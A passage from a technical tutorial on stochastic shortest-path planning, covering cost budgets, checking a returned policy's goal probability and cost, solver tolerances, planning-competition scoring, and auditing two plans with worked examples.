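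In a constrained Tireworld problem from 2017 with four rows of spare tires, a budget of 10 gave a goal probability of 0.66 and a budget of 20 gave 1.00. The extra 10 raised the goal probability by 0.34, at an average price of no more than about 29 per unit of probability. If the planner can choose at random between the policies for these two budgets, a budget of 15 must give at least 0.83, since following each policy half the time costs no more than 15 on average. By the same argument, if random choices are allowed, each further unit of budget adds no more probability than the one before.

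A budget limits the cost but doesn't protect the goal probability, which can fall to any level if the budget is too small. A modeller can also set a minimum goal probability, but there may be no plan that meets both limits. For the factory, no plan has a goal probability of at least 0.94 and costs at most $300. The planner can output the highest goal probability achievable for $300, which is 0.925, and the lowest cost of reaching 0.94, which is $420, so that someone can decide which limit to relax.

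#### Expected cost and the cost of one run

A limit on expected cost does not cap the cost of any single run. Suppose each attempt at a task costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.05, and the agent can try as often as it likes. Trying until it succeeds costs 20 on average, so an expected-cost budget of 20 allows a goal probability of 1. But about 4.6% of runs need more than 60 attempts, and no number of attempts is certain to be enough. If costs are never negative, the budget's only guarantee about single runs is that at most one in k costs k times the budget or more, so in this example at most a tenth of runs can cost 200 or more.

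A battery or a bank balance needs a hard cap, which the modeller can impose by including the remaining charge or money in the state. With a cap of 20 on every run, the agent in this example can make only 20 attempts, and its goal probability falls from 1 to about 0.64. SCC-SSP's budget B is a cap of this kind. In the 25-row Tireworld problems without extra spares, recording the cost so far increased the number of states from 1,302 to about 103,000.

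A hard cap can also make a policy take more risks as the remaining budget shrinks. For example, the robot at the door may no longer have enough budget left to use the crank, so it has to push.

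## Checking a finished policy

A solver usually reports a goal probability and an expected cost with the policy it returns. A reviewer should recalculate both from the policy before accepting it, because the reported figures may describe the best possible policy rather than the one returned.

### Recalculating probability and cost

The returned policy can fall short of pmax: a policy that waits forever preserves P* at every step and never reaches the goal. The policy's own goal probability satisfies

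P(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) P(s′)

with P equal to 1 at the goals. The reviewer can solve it with the same updates as for P*, starting from 0 at every other state. A max-prob policy should give P(s0) = pmax.

Teichteil-Königsbuch derives a companion equation for cost, which he used to evaluate the policies of rival planners. Let M(s) be the expected cost from s when only successful runs contribute. Then

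M(s) = P(s) C(s, π(s)) + Σ T(s, π(s), s′) M(s′)

and the success-only cost is M(s0) / P(s0). For the robot that can only push the door, P is 5/6 and M is 1.39, which gives 1.67 as before. These equations work for any fixed policy that can reach the goal, including one whose goal probability is below pmax. For the all-runs cost, the reviewer solves K(s) = C(s, π(s)) + Σ T(s, π(s), s′) K(s′), with K equal to 0 at goals and dead ends.

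A check for loops needs no probabilities. From every state the policy can visit, except dead ends, there must be some route to a goal under the policy. If every action also preserves P*, a policy that passes this check attains pmax. Bryce and Buffet (2008), in *6th International Planning Competition*, describe a similar check for problems that list each action's possible outcomes without their probabilities. Planners had to write their policies to a file, and a program verified that a goal remained reachable from every state the policy could visit. A planner that failed was disqualified from that problem.

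The reviewer should also look for states without an action. In Steinmetz and colleagues' framework, a policy may mark a state "don't care" when the rest of the policy already achieves enough goal probability. Any action is acceptable in such a state if the user only wants to meet a threshold, but an arbitrary action could lower the goal probability below pmax or raise the cost.

These calculations can't detect a mistake in the goal itself. The International Planning Competition's *Results* page for 2008 lists an error in one test problem, Rectangle Tireworld, whose goal did not require the agent to be alive. A dead agent could use an action called "ghostTeleport" to move anywhere at low cost. A policy that exploited this could pass every numerical check, so a reviewer should also read a few successful runs.

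### Tolerance as hidden slack

Solvers treat two goal probabilities as equal when they differ by less than some tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 10⁻⁶ and a state offers these two actions, each of which ends the run:

| Action | Goal probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9000005 | 50 |
| Quick | 0.9000000 | 10 |

The probabilities differ by 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the solver treats them as tied and selects the quick action. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁷, it selects the careful one. The quick action may well be more sensible, because the implied price of the careful one is 80 million. But the solver did not use that price, and it would also have selected the quick action if the careful one had cost 10.01.

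Deliberate slack limits the loss over the whole plan, whereas this tolerance applies again at every step. Suppose each action lowers the best remaining chance of success by at most ε on average, and every run ends in a goal or a dead end after an average of N steps. The policy's goal probability is then at least

pmax − ε × N

and it can be as low as that if every action loses the full ε. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and 50 steps, the loss is at most 0.00005. If runs averaged 149,000 steps, as the successful runs of Storm's policy did on one Frozen Lake grid, the loss could reach 0.15. If the policy can loop forever, the formula gives no protection, and the loss can be as large as pmax.

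Setting the tolerance to zero causes the opposite error. Suppose one action reaches the goal through two outcomes with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, and another reaches it through a single outcome with probability 0.3. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ larger than 0.3, so a solver with no tolerance would select the first action however much more it cost. For a small problem, a modeller can avoid this by using exact fractions.

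Many solvers also use a tolerance to decide when to stop updating P*. For the drone that can keep trying to escape from the tree, P* is 1, but the first update from 0 raises the estimate only to 10⁻⁶, its chance of success per attempt. A solver that stops when no value changes by more than 10⁻⁶ stops after this update and returns 10⁻⁶ instead of 1.

Small changes between updates therefore do not prove that the values are accurate. A more reliable method is to keep a lower and an upper bound on pmax and stop when they are close enough. Steinmetz and colleagues use the name ApproxProb for the objective of finding the maximum goal probability to within a chosen accuracy. In problems with loops, the solver must remove traps before it can rely on the upper bound.

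Bounds on the goal probability can also end a review early. If the user requires a goal probability of 0.9, the review can stop once the upper bound falls below 0.9, because no plan can qualify, or once the lower bound reaches 0.9, because a suitable plan exists. In Steinmetz and colleagues' tests, stopping early this way raised the share of problems solved by 8% for a threshold of 0.2 and by 7% for a threshold of 0.9.

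A reviewer without access to bounds can solve the problem again with a much smaller tolerance, such as 10⁻⁹. If the plan changes, the reviewer should recalculate the cost and the probability of reaching the goal for both versions, then compare the safer version's extra cost with its gain in probability.

### Cost averages at unequal success rates

Suppose a courier has 100 deliveries, 80 easy and 20 hard. Plan X completes all of them, at a cost of 10 for each easy delivery and 60 for each hard one. Plan Y completes the easy deliveries at a cost of 12 each and fails on all the hard ones at a cost of 15 each.

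| | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Success-only cost | 20 | 12 |
| All-runs cost | 20 | 12.6 |
| Cost per success | 20 | 15.75 |
| Cost of an easy delivery | 10 | 12 |

Plan Y costs more on every delivery that both plans complete. All three of its average costs are still lower, including those that count failed runs, because it never incurs the full cost of a hard delivery.

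On Teichteil-Königsbuch's grid with doors that can close permanently, GPCI's rivals succeeded less often than GPCI. He calls the planners' average costs over successful runs "not comparable" in that case because they cover different paths. If a simulator can give two plans the same deliveries and chance events, the reviewer can compare their costs on the runs that both complete. Otherwise, the success rate should appear beside the cost.

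### How the planning competitions scored plans

The International Planning Competition added a probabilistic track in 2004. A server simulated each problem 30 times per planner. The main ranking awarded points for reaching the goal (500 unless the problem set its own reward) and subtracted the cost of every action. Teichteil-Königsbuch writes that past competitions ranked planners partly by their probability of reaching the goal and the cost of successful runs alone, but the 2004 score also subtracted the costs of failed runs. It therefore worked like a dead-end penalty, with a fixed value for success. A separate ranking ignored costs and counted only successes.

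In one of the 2004 problems, a version of Tireworld, maximizing the expected score led to a very different plan from the one the lexicographic criterion would choose. A car with a flat tire and no spare could call a repair service for a penalty of 100 points, which equaled the reward for arriving, so abandoning the trip was better for the score. The plan with the highest expected score arrived only about 57% of the time and scored just under 45. Taking the shortest route and calling for every repair guaranteed arrival, but its expected score was −29. A safest-then-cheapest planner would have used the repair service when necessary, because pmax was 1 and could not be achieved without it.

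In *Results of Probabilistic Track in the 5th International Planning Competition*, Bonet and Givan (2006) ranked four planners by how many of 4,050 simulated rounds they completed, keeping this separate from other measures. The winner, FPG, completed 54%. The planner Paragraph came third with 16%, although it had the lowest average time per round, about a twelfth of FPG's.

In 2008, the organizers raised the number of trials per problem from 30 to 100 and gave each planner 45 minutes for planning and execution. Bryce and Buffet planned to attach a large reward to each success or a large cost to each failure, so the score again combined probability and cost. A trial ended when the planner succeeded or reached a maximum number of steps. This step limit made endless loops count as failures, but it also penalized slow plans that were certain to succeed. Steinmetz and colleagues note that the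 competition's time limit also favored policies that reach the goal quickly.

Even 100 trials give only a rough estimate of goal probability. A plan that reaches the goal with probability 0.95 will succeed 91 to 99 times in about 97% of such tests. That is precise enough to detect a bad plan, but the lexicographic criterion can depend on differences in goal probability that are thousands of times smaller.

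### An audit of two plans

Suppose a solver returns plan B, which reaches the goal with probability 0.9501 at a cost of 500. Recalculating confirms both figures, and 0.9501 is pmax. Each run costs the same whether it succeeds or fails, so the average cost over successful runs equals the average over all runs.

These figures give no hint that a much cheaper plan might be almost as safe. To find out, the reviewer solves the problem again with a floor slightly below pmax and obtains plan A, which reaches the goal with probability 0.9500 at a cost of 20. The implied price of choosing B is

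(500 − 20) / (0.9501 − 0.9500) = 4,800,000

per unit of probability. Over 10,000 runs, B costs 4.8 million more and produces one more success on average.

The solver has applied the lexicographic criterion correctly. Whether to accept B depends on the cost of failure. If a failure costs 100,000, the expected total is 5,020 for A and 5,490 for B, so the reviewer should reject B. B is better only if a failure costs more than 4.8 million. With the 500-point reward from 2004, the expected score would be 455 for A and about −25 for B.

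#### Telling the plans apart by simulation

Simulation could hardly detect B's advantage. Suppose the reviewer wants a test that has a 5% chance of reporting a difference between equally safe plans, in either direction, and an 80% chance of detecting the actual difference. The standard approximation for the number of runs of each plan is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB) ] / (pB − pA)²

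where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%. Substituting the two goal probabilities gives

n = 7.84 × 0.0949 / 0.0001² ≈ 74 million

At a thousand runs per second, a simulator would need nearly 21 hours for each plan.

Using the same chance events for both plans can greatly reduce this number. In the best case, B succeeds whenever A does, and in one more run out of 10,000. Only pairs of runs with different results count, and six of them, all in B's favor, are enough to pass the 5% test. About 80,000 pairs give an 80% chance of finding at least six.

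Solving the equations for P avoids sampling, but the answer is only as accurate as the model. Suppose A's only risk is a lock that jams, and the modeller estimated the probability of a jam as 0.05 from 10,000 trials. The estimate has a standard error of about 0.002, roughly 20 times the difference between the plans. If B carries a different risk, the data are not precise enough to show which plan is safer. If both plans depend on the same lock, most of the error may cancel, and the ranking can be more reliable than either probability.

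#### Figures to report

If the solver used a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and B takes 30 steps on average, the report on B should include these figures:

- **Goal probability:** pmax is 0.9501, and B attains it.
- **Cost:** both the success-only cost and the all-runs cost are 500.
- **Cheapest plan just below pmax:** A, with a goal probability of 0.9500 and a cost of 20.
- **Implied price of choosing B:** 4.8 million per additional expected success.
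- **Tolerance:** 10⁻⁶ per step, which could lower the goal probability by at most 0.00003 over 30 steps.
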